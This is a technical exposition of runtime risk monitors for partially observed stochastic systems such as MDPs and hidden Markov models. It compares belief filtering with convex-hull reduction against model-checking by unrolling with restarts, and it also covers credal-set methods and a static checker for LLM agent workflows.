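Planning is much harder under partial observation. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. The result also holds for agents that only need to avoid certain states, and for approximate versions of these problems. The proof adapts a known result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of letters and change state at random after each one. No algorithm can decide whether some string makes such a machine accept with probability above a threshold. If the letters are actions, the automaton is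 a POMDP in which all states look the same, and the string is a plan.

Even small models can have this problem. Rote (2024) showed that the automaton problem remains undecidable for one fixed machine with 11 states, where the only input is the starting distribution. In a later version, Rote needs only six states by giving each state a number instead of a yes-or-no verdict, much as a state-risk function does.

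### Why having the trace helps

Part of the advantage comes from measuring an algorithm's running time against the length of its input. A trace of a million observations is a million items long, so an algorithm that processes it in a million steps counts as efficient. The same million steps would count as exponential if the input were just the number 1,000,000, which is only seven digits long. Junges and colleagues point out that their result therefore depends on the trace not being compressed.

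A monitor has to evaluate only the trace it receives. With three possible observations at each step, there are about 3.5 billion traces of length 20, and checking in advance that a monitor gives the right verdict on all of them is a much harder problem.

The trace also has a fixed length, whereas Madani and colleagues allow plans of any length. A planner must choose the same action in two situations that look alike to the agent, so it can't make each choice independently. The monitor's worst-case scheduler chooses actions based on the true state. This makes the trace risk pessimistic, but it also makes the risk easy to compute, because the calculation can settle the choice in each state and at each step separately.

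### Using both

The monitor of Junges and colleagues combines the two kinds of analysis. The model checker computes r before the run, and the monitor looks up the stored values during it. If r assumes the worst future choices, the result covers the worst past and future choices.

The stored values can also help decide whether to build a monitor. A trace risk is an average of state risks, so it cannot exceed the largest r among the reachable states. If that maximum is below the threshold, no trace will trigger an alarm, and a monitor based on this model is pointless. If the initial state has a high r, the design probably needs to change before anyone considers a monitor.

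One run proves nothing about the others, but records of many runs can support a statistical estimate. Aceto and colleagues consider a system restarted every morning, with a monitor that always reaches a correct verdict in finite time. The share of runs the monitor accepts then estimates the probability that the system satisfies the monitored property, without a model of the system. If 300 independent runs all pass, for example, a violation probability above 1% is unlikely, because at 1% all 300 would pass only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The estimate only applies to future runs under the same conditions. At an airport, for example, the old record may no longer be relevant after new drivers are hired.

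An offline proof covers all runs of the model. If fog doubles the error rate of a plane's perception module, the proof still holds for the model, but the model no longer describes the plane. A monitor that uses the same model has the same wrong error rate, so it isn't an independent safeguard against modeling errors like this one. However, the monitor does receive new observations, which can reveal that the model no longer fits.

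### Monitors that return true or false

The classical monitors that return "true", "false" or "inconclusive" use no model of the system, and they return "true" or "false" only when that verdict is certain. According to Fischer, an earlier survey of 97 formulas based on common software specifications found 43 for which such a monitor always returns "inconclusive".

Monitors that require certainty are poorly suited to noisy sensors. After the trace dry, icy, icy in the icy-road model, such a monitor cannot determine whether the car is still on the road, while the risk monitor gives a probability of 0.59 that it is not. Aceto and colleagues also considered monitors that have no model and whose probability of accepting or rejecting may be off by a fixed factor, and proved that tolerating this error does not let them cover any additional properties.

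Fischer's monitor for unknown Markov chains always answers "true" or "false" with a level of confidence, and may later change its answer. Its only inputs are the sequence of states and a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can occur. It builds the Markov chain most likely to have produced that sequence, which contains only the states and transitions seen so far. Fischer proves that in this chain the run will satisfy the property with probability either 0 or 1, so the monitor answers "false" or "true" accordingly.

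Suppose a server keeps cycling through "idle", "request" and "answer", and the property is that every request eventually gets an answer. The reconstructed chain contains only this cycle, so the verdict is "true". If the server later enters a "stuck" state and stays there, the verdict changes to "false".

The confidence is a lower bound on the likelihood ratio between the reconstructed chain and the best chain that would give the opposite verdict. In the server example, the opposite verdict requires a transition that has not occurred yet, say from "request" to "stuck". If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.05, the chance of never seeing this one in 100 requests is at most 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The trace is therefore about 170 times more likely under the chain without the transition. Fischer proves that the verdict eventually becomes correct and that the confidence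 then grows without limit, but the user never knows for certain that the verdict has become correct.

This confidence is not the probability that the run will satisfy the property. That probability would require treating the system as a random draw from some collection of Markov chains, and Fischer objects that engineers design systems rather than draw them at random. The trace risk assigns no probabilities to schedulers for much the same reason. The two monitors suit different tasks. Fischer's must observe the states directly and cannot handle nondeterministic choices, and its verdict about what happens eventually is of little use when a plane must respond within seconds.

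### Static checks of agent workflows

Developers of language-model agents face the same choice between checking an agent before it runs and checking it during the run. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for agents whose workflow is a graph, with nodes for steps such as calling the language model, using a tool or getting human approval. The tool extracts the graph from programs written in four agent frameworks, including LangGraph and AutoGen, and searches it for defects.

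In one example, an agent sorts incoming emails into urgent and normal. A developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. A runtime check can detect this only once a normal email arrives. The static check finds the dead end immediately and prints the path that leads to it.

The tool also checks rules about the order of events, such as "a human must review every drafted email". It turns each rule into a small automaton, which it can either run on live events or combine with the graph to search all paths. Xavier and colleagues tried both on 18 workflows, with ten random traces per workflow. The search of all paths found one missing review that did not show up in the random traces. It also found structural defects in five workflows. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and included typical mistakes, so these numbers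 do not indicate how common such defects are in real agents.

Their graphs contain no probabilities, so they are closer to Kripke structures than to MDPs. The search treats every conditional branch as possible, so it may report violations on paths that the program would never take. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The tool does not examine the text that the language model writes. Some frameworks let a program change its workflow during a run, for instance by adding another agent, and the earlier guarantees may not hold after such a change unless the tool checks the new graph.

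## Tracking the possible states: filtering and its exponential cost

Filtering means updating an estimate of the current state after each new observation, so the monitor doesn't have to reprocess the whole trace. The monitor stores a set of states for a Kripke structure, one belief for a hidden Markov model, and a set of beliefs for an MDP. Junges and colleagues show that a set of states or a single belief takes little computation to update, while a set of beliefs can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

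### A set of states

In a Kripke structure, the monitor begins with the set of starting states that can produce the first observation. When a new observation z arrives, the monitor replaces this set with the states that can produce z and that one action can reach from a state in the old set.

In the airport model without its probabilities, the trace "right", "middle", "left" leaves four possible states. The last report rules out every state with the vehicle on the right, because the perception module never reports "left" for a vehicle there.

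The trace risk is the highest r in the set. Each update goes through the model's transitions once, so the total time is proportional to the trace length times the number of transitions. Memory use is one bit per state, regardless of trace length.

### One belief

In a hidden Markov model, the monitor stores a probability for each state. Write P(s, t) for the probability of moving from s to t, and obs(t, z) for the probability that t produces the observation z. The new belief is

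bel′(t) = obs(t, z) · [sum over s of bel(s) · P(s, t)] / N,

where N is the sum of the numerators over all states t. The bracket predicts where the system has moved, the factor obs(t, z) corrects the prediction, and N makes the probabilities add up to one. In the airport example with a fixed action, predictions of 1/2 each and probabilities of 1/3 and 3/4 for the report "middle" gave the belief 4/13 and 9/13.

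The trace risk is the average of r under the belief. Junges and colleagues bound the total time by the product of the trace length, the number of states and the number of transitions. The monitor stores only one number per state, but if it calculates with exact fractions, the number of digits in them can grow in proportion to the trace length. Rounding every probability up to a fixed number of digits prevents this growth. The rounding error accumulates, but it is always on the cautious side.

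### A set of beliefs

In an MDP, the update also depends on what the scheduler does in each state. Let c(s, a) be the probability that it picks action a in state s. Then

bel′(t) = obs(t, z) · [sum over s of bel(s) · sum over a of c(s, a) · P(s, a, t)] / N.

The monitor must apply every possible c to every belief in the old set, and the resulting beliefs form the new set. Junges and colleagues prove that the trace risk is the highest average of r under any belief in this set.

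A scheduler can use the whole past, but making c depend only on the current state rules out no beliefs. If a scheduler chooses differently after two paths that end in the same state, averaging those choices into a single random choice for that state gives the same belief.

Suppose, for illustration, that an order to wait lowers the chance that the vehicle moves from the right to the middle from 1/2 to 1/20. After the report "middle", the products are 19/20 × 1/3 ≈ 0.317 for the right and 1/20 × 3/4 ≈ 0.038 for the middle. Normalizing them gives a belief of 0.89 for the right and 0.11 for the middle, instead of 0.31 and 0.69. The plane received the same reports in both cases, so the difference comes only from the assumed order.

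The next report multiplies the possibilities again. Start from 4/13 and 9/13, and let the report be "left". Junges and colleagues compare two schedulers. One keeps the earlier action in both states, which gives the probability of about 0.999 that the vehicle is on the left and the plane in D0. The other changes the action only for a vehicle on the right, which now does not perceive the plane's progress. In that case the plane stays in D1, and the vehicle moves to the middle with probability 1/2. The arithmetic is:

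- from the right to the middle, with the plane in D1: 4/13 × 1/2 × 1/8 ≈ 0.0192
- from the middle to the left, with the plane in D0: 9/13 × 99/100 × 19/20 ≈ 0.6511
- still in the middle, with the plane in D0: 9/13 × 1/100 × 1/100 ≈ 0.0001
- sum: about 0.6704

Dividing by the sum gives a belief of 0.029, 0.971 and 0.0001. If r is 1 only in the feared state, with the vehicle in the middle and the plane in D0, this change hardly affects the risk. If r also counts collisions a few steps ahead, the 0.029 matters, because it is the probability that the vehicle is in the middle while the plane is still approaching.

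These are two of infinitely many beliefs, since c(s, a) can be any number between 0 and 1. A monitor needs a finite way to store them all.

### Why the corners are enough

A belief can be drawn as a point. With two possible states, one number describes the belief, so the point lies on a line segment. With three states it lies in a triangle, and with four in a tetrahedron.

After the report "middle", the probability that the vehicle is on the right is 0.31 if it had no order to wait and 0.89 if it had one. If the scheduler chooses between the two by tossing a fair coin, the prediction before the report is 0.725 for the right and 0.275 for the middle, and Bayes' rule updates these to 0.54 and 0.46. The updated probability for the right lies between 0.31 and 0.89 but below their midpoint of 0.60, because the belief without the order gets more weight. The report "middle" has probability 0.54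 without the order and 0.35 with it.

More generally, mixing actions always produces a weighted average of the beliefs that the unmixed actions produce. The set of beliefs is therefore *convex*, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

The risk of a belief is linear because it is a sum of probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number r(s). A linear function on a polygon reaches its maximum at a corner. Junges and colleagues conclude that the monitor can find the trace risk by checking only the corners of the set. They also prove that the number of corners is finite and that every corner of the new set comes from a corner of the old one. To compute the new corners, the monitor needs only the rules c that pick a single action in each state. It can permanently discard beliefs that are not corners, because each is an average of corners, and later observations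 cannot make an average riskier than all the beliefs in it.

The argument fails for conditional value at risk, which is not linear, so the riskiest belief may then lie between the corners.

A five-state example from Junges and colleagues shows the reduction at work. The sensor shows z1 in the states s2 and s4, and z0 in s0, s1 and s3. The system starts in s0 and has these actions:

- from s0: move to s1, or move to s1 with probability 3/4 and to s3 with probability 1/4
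- from s1: move to s0, or stay in s1, or move to s1 or s3 with probability 1/2 each
- from s3: move to s0 or s3 with probability 1/2 each, or move to s2 or s4 with probability 1/2 each

After z0, z0, the set is a line segment. At one end, the system is certainly in s1. At the other, it is in s1 with probability 3/4 and in s3 with probability 1/4. After a third z0, applying every definite rule to these two ends gives six different beliefs.

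| Belief | s0 | s1 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| d | 7/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| e | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| f | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 |

Belief f is a mixture of beliefs a, b and c with weights 1/8, 5/8 and 1/4, so the monitor can delete it. The other five beliefs are corners of the convex hull.

The prototype by Junges and colleagues finds such mixtures with a constraint solver, which checks whether a belief can be produced from the others using non-negative weights that sum to one. Standard convex hull programs, such as Quickhull, would need substantial changes because they are designed for points that spread out in every dimension, and a set of beliefs often spans fewer dimensions.

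If the observations narrow the system down to two possible states, the set has at most two corners, however many schedulers there are. With three or more possible states, the number of corners has no fixed limit.

### A model with exponentially many corners

Updating one belief can produce as many new beliefs as there are ways to pick one action in every possible state. With ten possible states and four actions in each, that is 4^10, or about a million. Many of these may coincide or lie inside the hull, but Junges and colleagues prove that the reduction can still leave exponentially many. They construct a family of MDPs in which the model with 2n + 1 states has 2^n corners after every trace of more than two observations.

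For n = 3, the model has a starting state and three pairs of states, each with a "high" and a "low" state: h1 and l1, h2 and l2, h3 and l3. From the starting state, the system moves to each of these six states with probability 1/6 and then never leaves that state's pair. Within a pair, the scheduler chooses between actions that the monitor cannot tell apart. The monitor receives the observation A at every step.

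Each pair holds a total probability of 1/3. The scheduler can choose actions that put all of it in the pair's high state or all of it in the low state, independently for each pair. If 1 stands for high and 0 for low, the belief 100 has probability 1/3 in each of h1, l2 and l3. The eight beliefs of this kind are the corners of a cube, so none of them is a mixture of the others.

Each additional pair adds two states and doubles the number of corners. With ten pairs, the model has 21 states and 1,024 corners. With thirty, it has 61 states and more than a billion corners, far too many to update while a plane is landing.

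The set is still easy to describe in this family. It contains every belief that splits each pair's share between high and low in any proportion, so two inequalities per pair describe it, or 60 for thirty pairs. Junges and colleagues consider storing the set as a list of constraints instead of corners. Calculating the risk from such a list would be standard, but they leave open whether a monitor can efficiently build a short list and update it at every step. Their second algorithm avoids the problem by not storing the set.

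### Dropping a corner

A monitor only needs the riskiest corner, but every corner is the riskiest for some r. If the monitor does not have r in advance, it therefore cannot keep just a few risky corners and discard the rest. For example, if r is 1 in h1, l2 and l3 and 0 in the other states, the belief 100 has a risk of 1, and no other corner has a risk above 2/3.

Junges and colleagues prove the stronger result that knowing r does not always help. Some MDPs with a fixed r have a trace with 2^n corners, none of which the monitor can safely drop, because whichever one it drops, some continuation of the trace makes it underestimate the risk. They describe this as a game in which the monitor deletes a belief and the environment then chooses observations for which the deletion matters.

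The model gets two extra states, a crash state with r = 1 and a permanently safe state. All states except the crash state have r = 0. The model also gets six signals, "high" and "low" for each pair. The signal "high 1" moves the system to the crash state if it was in h1 and to the safe state if it was in l1, and leaves it in place if it was in another pair. The signal "low 1" swaps these destinations for h1 and l1. Suppose that both the timing and the choice of signal are random, with the same probabilities in every state.

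Before any signal, all eight corners have the same risk, 0. Suppose the signals "high 1", "low 2" and "low 3" then arrive. Under the belief 100, each third of the probability has moved to the crash state, so the risk is 1. Under 101, the last third has moved to the safe state, so the risk is 2/3. A monitor that had dropped 100 would report at most 2/3, so with a threshold of 0.9 it would fail to raise the alarm. The same problem arises if the monitor drops any of the other seven corners, since each has its own matching sequence of signals.

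The published proof sketch has a gap because each signal in it reveals an action that the scheduler picked. Suppose the monitor has dropped 100 and kept 101. A scheduler could pick a different action in h3 at the last step, which would produce a different signal. Receiving "low 3" would then rule out h3 and leave all the remaining probability in the crash state, so the monitor would correctly report 1 despite the missing corner. If chance draws the signals, as above, the scheduler cannot do this and the theorem holds.

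The theorem concerns exact answers, and in this family of models an approximate answer takes much less computation. With n pairs, dropping one corner lowers the reported risk after such a sequence by only 1/n. Even a monitor that kept just the all-high and all-low corners would report at least half of the true risk, because every pattern agrees with one of them in at least half of its positions. This guarantee does not extend to other models.

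### Rounding small probabilities to zero

Another shortcut is to keep all the beliefs but set their smallest entries to zero, so that each covers fewer states. The five-state example shows how this can fail.

After the observations z0, z0, one corner assigns probability 3/4 to s1 and 1/4 to s3. If the monitor rounds the 1/4 down to 0, both corners assign probability 1 to s1. But s1 leads only to s0, s1 and s3, which all show z0, so if the next observation is z1, the monitor assigns the trace probability 0. Under the convention that 0/0 = 0, it then reports a risk of 0.

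The system must have been in s3 and is now in s2 or s4, with probability 1/2 each, so the true risk is the average of r(s2) and r(s4). Since r can be any non-negative number, Junges and colleagues conclude that the error has no upper bound. If r is a probability, the error can still reach its maximum of 1, in which case the monitor reports no danger when failure is certain.

The observation z1 rules out every state except s3, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of having been in s3 from 1/4 to 1. Any nonzero probability, even one in a million, would also rise to 1.

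A monitor could treat an impossible trace as an alarm, which would solve the problem in this example but would not help if the sensor were slightly noisy. Suppose a dangerous state has a probability of one in a million, and an observation arrives that is a million times more likely in that state than in the others. The correct belief in the dangerous state is then about 1/2. A monitor that had rounded the probability to zero would calculate that the observation was unlikely but possible, and would keep reporting that the system is safe.

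The fixed-precision method for hidden Markov models rounds up, so it never removes a state that is still possible. Its errors can cause false alarms but not missed alarms.

### Sets of distributions in other fields

Statisticians and philosophers have studied sets of probability distributions for decades under the name *imprecise probability*. A convex set of distributions is called a *credal set*, and applying Bayes' rule to each member is called the generalised Bayes rule. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) traces credal sets to Isaac Levi and Peter Walley. It also describes imprecise Markov chains, for which one computes the lowest and highest expected values over all admissible transition probabilities. The trace risk is one such highest expected value, conditional on the trace having occurred.

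The hidden Markov model also has an imprecise version. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) defines it as a chain of hidden states, each linked to an observation, with sets of probability distributions in place of single distributions.

The number of cases can double with each unknown here too. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose chance of moving forward successfully is between 0.6 and 0.9. Two such moves require 2² = 4 calculations, one for each combination of the extreme values. The probability that both moves succeed ranges from 0.36 to 0.81.

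*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) is the work closest to a runtime monitor, and it cites imprecise hidden Markov models as part of the approach it follows. It considers agents that perceive the world through a neural network, such as an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The transition probabilities are known, but the network's error rates are estimated from a limited number of labelled examples, so each rate is given as an interval. Every combination of rates within the intervals gives its own belief, and the program uses the resulting set of beliefs to decide which actions to allow.

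Scarbro and Mangal also find that computing the exact set of beliefs is intractable in general. They enlarge the set to a simpler shape described by linear constraints, and update it with linear programming. The enlarged set keeps every belief in the exact set, so the highest risk over it is never too low, but it can be too high, which makes the monitor more cautious. The method works on their smaller models but does not scale to the largest ones. A variant that needs less computation tracks only a sample of beliefs from inside the set. It handles larger models, but they give no safety guarantee for it because, like any method that leaves beliefs out, it may miss the one with the highest risk.

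Another reason their set is larger than necessary is that the calculation allows the network's error rate in each situation to take a new value within its interval at every step, although the rate is fixed. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, study this distinction for agents that plan under uncertainty. In their example of a delivery drone, a dented blade causes drift with an unknown but constant probability, while wind causes drift with a probability that changes during the flight. If the agent can observe the state, the best achievable result is often the same under both assumptions, but Bovy and colleagues prove that it can differ under partial observation.

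The difference can greatly change the risk a monitor computes. In the two-state system from before, the dangerous state B has a probability of 0.01 and shows x or y with probability 1/2 each. The safe state A shows x with an unknown probability q between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise shows y. The monitor receives x and then y. If q can change between steps, the worst case is q = 0.1 at the first step and q = 0.9 at the second. The trace then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in A, against 0.25 in B, and the risk is about 0.20. If q is constant, the trace has a probability of at least 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in A, and the risk is at most about 0.027.

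The scheduler in an MDP can choose again at every step, so the monitor of Junges and colleagues would report the higher figure. This suits a driver who may change their mind, but it is too pessimistic for a sensor with a constant, unknown error rate. Using the lower figure would make filtering harder, because the monitor would have to store which value of q led to each belief. Scarbro and Mangal let the rates vary partly so that their program could update its set from one step to the next without returning to the full history.

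## Computing the worst-case risk by model checking

Filtering can need exponential memory because the stored beliefs have to cover every way the trace might continue. The trace risk R(τ) is a single number for a trace already observed, and Junges and colleagues found a way to compute it without storing beliefs. From the model and the trace, they build a larger MDP in which the highest probability of reaching a certain goal state equals the trace risk. Model checkers routinely compute such probabilities.

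### Unrolling the model along the trace

The construction has four steps.

1. Split every state that can produce several observations into several states, one per observation. Suppose a state shows z0 with probability 1/4 and z1 with probability 3/4. A transition that used to enter it with probability 1/2 now enters the first copy with probability 1/8 and the second with probability 3/8.
2. Divide r and λ by the largest state risk. All state risks then lie between 0 and 1 and can serve as probabilities.
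3. Copy the model once for each observation in the trace. Transitions lead from each copy to the next, so a state in the unrolled model records both where the system is and how many observations have arrived. In the last copy, each state s leads to a goal state with probability r(s) and to a sink with probability 1 − r(s).
4. Compare each state's observation with the trace. If they differ, delete the state's outgoing transitions and send the run back to the start, where chance draws a new starting state.

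For a small case, let the system start in s0 or s1 with probability 1/2 each, with r(s0) = 1 and r(s1) = 2. The state s0 always shows z0, and s1 is the noisy state from step 1. Junges and colleagues use these numbers with a trace of two observations, but a single z0 is enough to show the calculation. After scaling, the risks are 1/2 and 1. The run begins in s0 with probability 1/2, in the copy of s1 that shows z0 with probability 1/8, and in the copy that shows z1 with probability 3/8. The last of these contradicts the trace, so the run restarts. If x is the probability of reaching the goal, then

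x = 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/8 · 1 + 3/8 · x,

which gives x = 3/5. Undoing the scaling gives a trace risk of 6/5. Bayes' rule agrees: after z0 the belief is 4/5 for s0 and 1/5 for s1, and the average risk is 4/5 · 1 + 1/5 · 2 = 6/5.

### Why restarting gives the right number

The restarts imitate *rejection sampling*, a standard way to estimate a conditional probability by simulation. To estimate how often a car is off the road after the reports dry, icy, icy, one can simulate many drives, discard those with different reports, and compute the fraction of the remaining drives in which the car is off the road. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Computing Conditional Probabilities in Markovian Models Efficiently*, built this procedure into the MDP. They argue that discarding the contradictory runs does not change the proportions among the others, and that a matching run almost surely occurs eventually.

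Fix a scheduler, and let e be the probability that one attempt matches the trace and g the probability that it matches and reaches the goal. An attempt reaches the goal with probability g, starts again with probability 1 − e, and otherwise ends in the sink. The probability x of eventually reaching the goal therefore satisfies x = g + (1 − e) · x, which gives x = g/e. This is the trace-risk formula with Bayes' rule written out.

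In an MDP the scheduler could change its choices from one attempt to the next, but this can't raise the probability of reaching the goal above R. In every attempt, g is at most R times e. Summing over all attempts shows that the probability of reaching the goal is at most R times the probability that some attempt matches, which is at most 1. A scheduler that makes the trace impossible restarts forever and never reaches the goal, so its value is 0, consistent with the convention that 0/0 = 0.

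In the two-state example, the worst scheduler makes A show y, so every attempt that begins in A restarts. Each attempt begins in B with probability 0.01, so it takes 100 attempts on average to draw B, but the run eventually does and then goes to the goal, which makes the value 1. If a fair coin decides what A shows instead, half of the attempts that begin in A match the trace and end in the sink. The value x then satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.495x, which gives the earlier figure of about 0.02.

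In 2008, Miguel Andrés and Peter van Rossum published a method for computing conditional probabilities in MDPs. It remained the known method until 2014, but it took exponential time because it worked through the possible schedulers one by one. Andrés later suspected that the problem was inherently hard, but the restart construction solves it in polynomial time.

The restart trick fails for costs that build up during a run. In *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) give the example of a process that incurs a cost of 1 and then succeeds or fails with probability 1/2 each. Given success, the cost is 1. Restarting after each failure adds the costs of the failed attempts, which raises the expected total to 2. They also proved that deciding whether the highest conditional expected cost exceeds a threshold is PSPACE-complete, even for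 MDPs without loops. The problem is hard partly because the best action can depend on the cost so far. To maximize the conditional average, a scheduler should steer the run towards matching the evidence after a high-cost start, but away from it after a low-cost start so that the run is excluded from the average.

A monitor avoids this problem if r is an expected *future* cost, such as the time until a vehicle has crossed the runway. Each state then has one fixed number, which step 2 turns into a probability.

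### Polynomial size

The number of states in the unrolled model is at most the number in the split model times the length of the trace, plus two for the goal and the sink. Linear programming finds, in time polynomial in the model's size, the highest probability of reaching the goal, so the monitoring problem is in P.

The contrast with filtering is sharpest in the family of models with exponentially many corners. For the 61-state model with more than a billion corners, the unrolled version for 100 observations has at most 61 × 100 + 2 = 6,102 states. It can be this small because, as Junges and colleagues prove, the worst scheduler doesn't need the full history, only a rule that gives one action for each combination of state and step number. Linear programming finds the rule with the highest risk without listing the alternatives. Filtering does not use r, so it has to keep a belief for every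 rule that might be the worst.

The problem is also P-hard, because it includes an older P-hard problem as a special case. If all states have the same observation, the trace shows only how many steps have passed, and the trace risk can be the highest probability of reaching a target within that many steps. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that computing this probability is P-hard when the input lists the steps one by one.

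Unrolling can be slow on long traces, even though it takes polynomial time. A filter only updates its latest set of beliefs and does not store earlier observations. With unrolling, the model gets longer with each observation, and the monitor has to solve the whole model again. Even if each solution takes time proportional to the model's size, the total time grows with the square of the trace's length.

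### The 2021 experiment

Junges and colleagues compared the two algorithms on eight models from three families, using a prototype built on the model checker Storm. The airport family is a finer-grained version of the landing scene, the refuelling family models the robot that may run out of battery, and the evading family models the two robots that may collide. The "B" versions of the airport and refuelling families add the sensor with two internal states.

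For each model, a simulator produced 50 traces of up to 500 observations, picking the open choices at random. The monitor had one second to compute the risk after each observation. All runs used a single core of a laptop. The table gives how many of the 50 traces each method followed for 500 observations without a timeout.

| Model | States | Filtering with convex hulls | Unrolling, exact solver | Unrolling, approximate solver |
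|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport B, smaller | 20,232 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport B, larger | 41,820 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| Refuelling A | 45,073 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Refuelling B | 90,145 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Evading, hidden direction | 377,101 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
| Evading, limited view, smaller | 1,001 | 25 | 50 | 47 |
| Evading, limited view, larger | 2,161 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

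Filtering completed 226 of the 400 traces, while unrolling completed 351 with the exact solver and 375 with the approximate solver. For each model, filtering either completed every trace or failed on at least half of them. Without the convex-hull reduction, which deletes interior beliefs, filtering completed only 16 traces, so the reduction is essential in practice.

Where filtering worked, a late update in a 500-step trace took about 0.01 seconds, no longer than an early one. In the evading model with a hidden direction, the exact solver took 0.08 seconds on average by the end of the trace and up to 0.9 seconds, close to the limit. The approximate solver was much quicker on most models. For the airport A model, it took about 0.4 seconds to compute all 500 answers, compared with 3.7 seconds for filtering and 7.5 seconds for the exact solver.

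These results concern speed. The traces came from the same models the monitor used, so the experiment could not show whether the alarms would be right on a real aircraft or robot.

### Why the number of states matters less than it seems

Filtering handled the model with 377,101 states but nearly always failed on the one with 2,161. The number of states still possible after the trace, which Junges and colleagues call the *dimension* of the belief set, matters more than the total number of states.

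In the large evading model, the monitor observes everything except the direction the other robot prefers. There are four directions, so at most four states remain possible at any time. In the small model, the monitor observes the other robot only when it is in view. When it is out of view, it could be in many places and can choose among several directions at each. Each additional possible state with four actions can quadruple the number of new beliefs, and the convex-hull calculation also gets harder as the dimension rises.

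The dimension alone does not determine how hard filtering is. In the refuelling B model, up to ten states were possible at once, yet the monitor never stored more than eight beliefs. Junges and colleagues observe that in the airport A and refuelling A models the open choices barely affect the belief, so the corners do not multiply. Filtering is hardest when many states are possible and both chance and open choices affect how the probability spreads among them.

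Unrolling also works better when few states remain possible, because the monitor builds only the part of the unrolled model that is consistent with the trace. For the 377,101-state model, 500 complete copies, one for each time step, would have nearly 190 million states, but the monitor's unrolled model had 1,655 on average, or about three per time step.

### Unlikely traces and numerical trouble

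Restarts are awkward for the numerical methods that model checkers commonly use. *Value iteration* starts with a value of 0 for every state except the goal and repeatedly recalculates each value from those of the next states. In the two-state example, the worst scheduler's value follows the rule

new x = 0.01 + 0.99 · old x.

It climbs towards 1, but slowly. After 100 rounds it is still only 0.63.

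Now suppose B has a starting probability of one in ten million. The first round raises x from 0 to 0.0000001. A program that stops once no value changes by more than one in a million would stop there and report almost no risk, although the correct answer is 1. This error is especially serious in a safety monitor because it leads to a missed alarm. A solver that also computes an upper bound would not stop so early, but it might need tens of millions of rounds.

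This can happen without any unusual sensor readings, because any particular long trace is improbable. If each of 500 observations has a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the whole trace has a probability of about 10^−23, so almost every attempt ends in a restart.

Junges and colleagues report that unlikely traces caused numerical difficulty, especially for solvers based on value iteration. Their approximate solver, which uses *optimistic value iteration*, was usually the fastest, but it completed fewer traces than the exact solver on all three evading models. The exact solver uses *policy iteration*, which fixes a scheduler, solves the resulting equations with exact fractions, switches to better actions, and repeats until no switch helps. Slow convergence does not affect it, but the fractions can become long and require a lot of computation.

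### A test without restarts

The unrolled model has no loops until step 4 adds them. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, leave the restarts out and ask a different question. Call a run that matches the trace *evidence*. For a scheduler under which evidence has positive probability,

Pr(goal and evidence) / Pr(evidence) > λ

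holds exactly when

Pr(goal and evidence) − λ · Pr(evidence) > 0.

This multiplies both sides by a positive number and rearranges them, so the trace risk exceeds λ exactly when the highest value over all such schedulers of this difference is positive.

The difference is useful because it replaces a ratio, and maximising the ratio's numerator and denominator separately gives the wrong answer. In the two-state example, the highest probability of being in danger and showing x is 0.01. The highest probability of showing x is 1, under a scheduler that always picks x in A. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.01, but the trace risk is 1.

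With q again as the probability of picking x in A, the test value is 0.01 − λ · (0.01 + 0.99q). It is highest at q = 0, where it equals 0.01(1 − λ). This is positive for every threshold λ below 1, so the monitor raises an alarm at all of them. If B has a starting probability of one in ten million, the highest value shrinks to 0.0000001(1 − λ), but it is still positive, and the program does not have to wait for convergence.

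Češka and colleagues compute the highest difference as an expected reward. In a monitor's unrolled model, a run that matches the trace and ends in state s earns r(s) − λ, with both numbers scaled as before, and a run that contradicts the trace earns 0. The expected reward is then the difference above, and the worst scheduler is the one that makes it largest. For a trace of n observations z1 to zn, the calculation runs backwards:

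- V_n(s) = obs(s, zn) · (r(s) − λ)
- V_i(s) = obs(s, zi) · max over a of [sum over t of P(s, a, t) · V_{i+1}(t)]

As before, obs(s, z) is the probability that state s produces observation z. Averaging V_1 over the starting distribution gives the test value. The program uses each transition of the unrolled model once, so the running time is proportional to the model's size. Češka and colleagues prove this linear bound for every MDP without loops.

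### The runway example

*noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) presents a programming language for models that combine chance, open choices and observations, and introduces it with a simplified airport. A vehicle starts to the left of the runway and crosses to the right. At each step it advances with probability 1/2 if it drives slowly and 3/4 if it drives fast, but how it chooses its speed is unknown. After each step, a sensor reports the vehicle's position as left, runway or right. The report is correct 90% of the time and otherwise is one of the three positions chosen at random. For the sequence of reports left, runway, right, the program computes a probability of at most about 3.6% that the vehicle is still on the runway.

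The backward calculation shows how a monitor with a threshold of 3% would reach its verdict. A correct report has probability 28/30, because the random pick is right a third of the time, and each wrong report has probability 1/30. Let r be 1 on the runway and 0 elsewhere. The values, in thousandths, are:

| Vehicle's position | Third report ("right") | Second report ("runway") | First report ("left") |
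|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1.00 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| On the runway | 32.33 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Right | −28.00 | −0.93 | not reachable |

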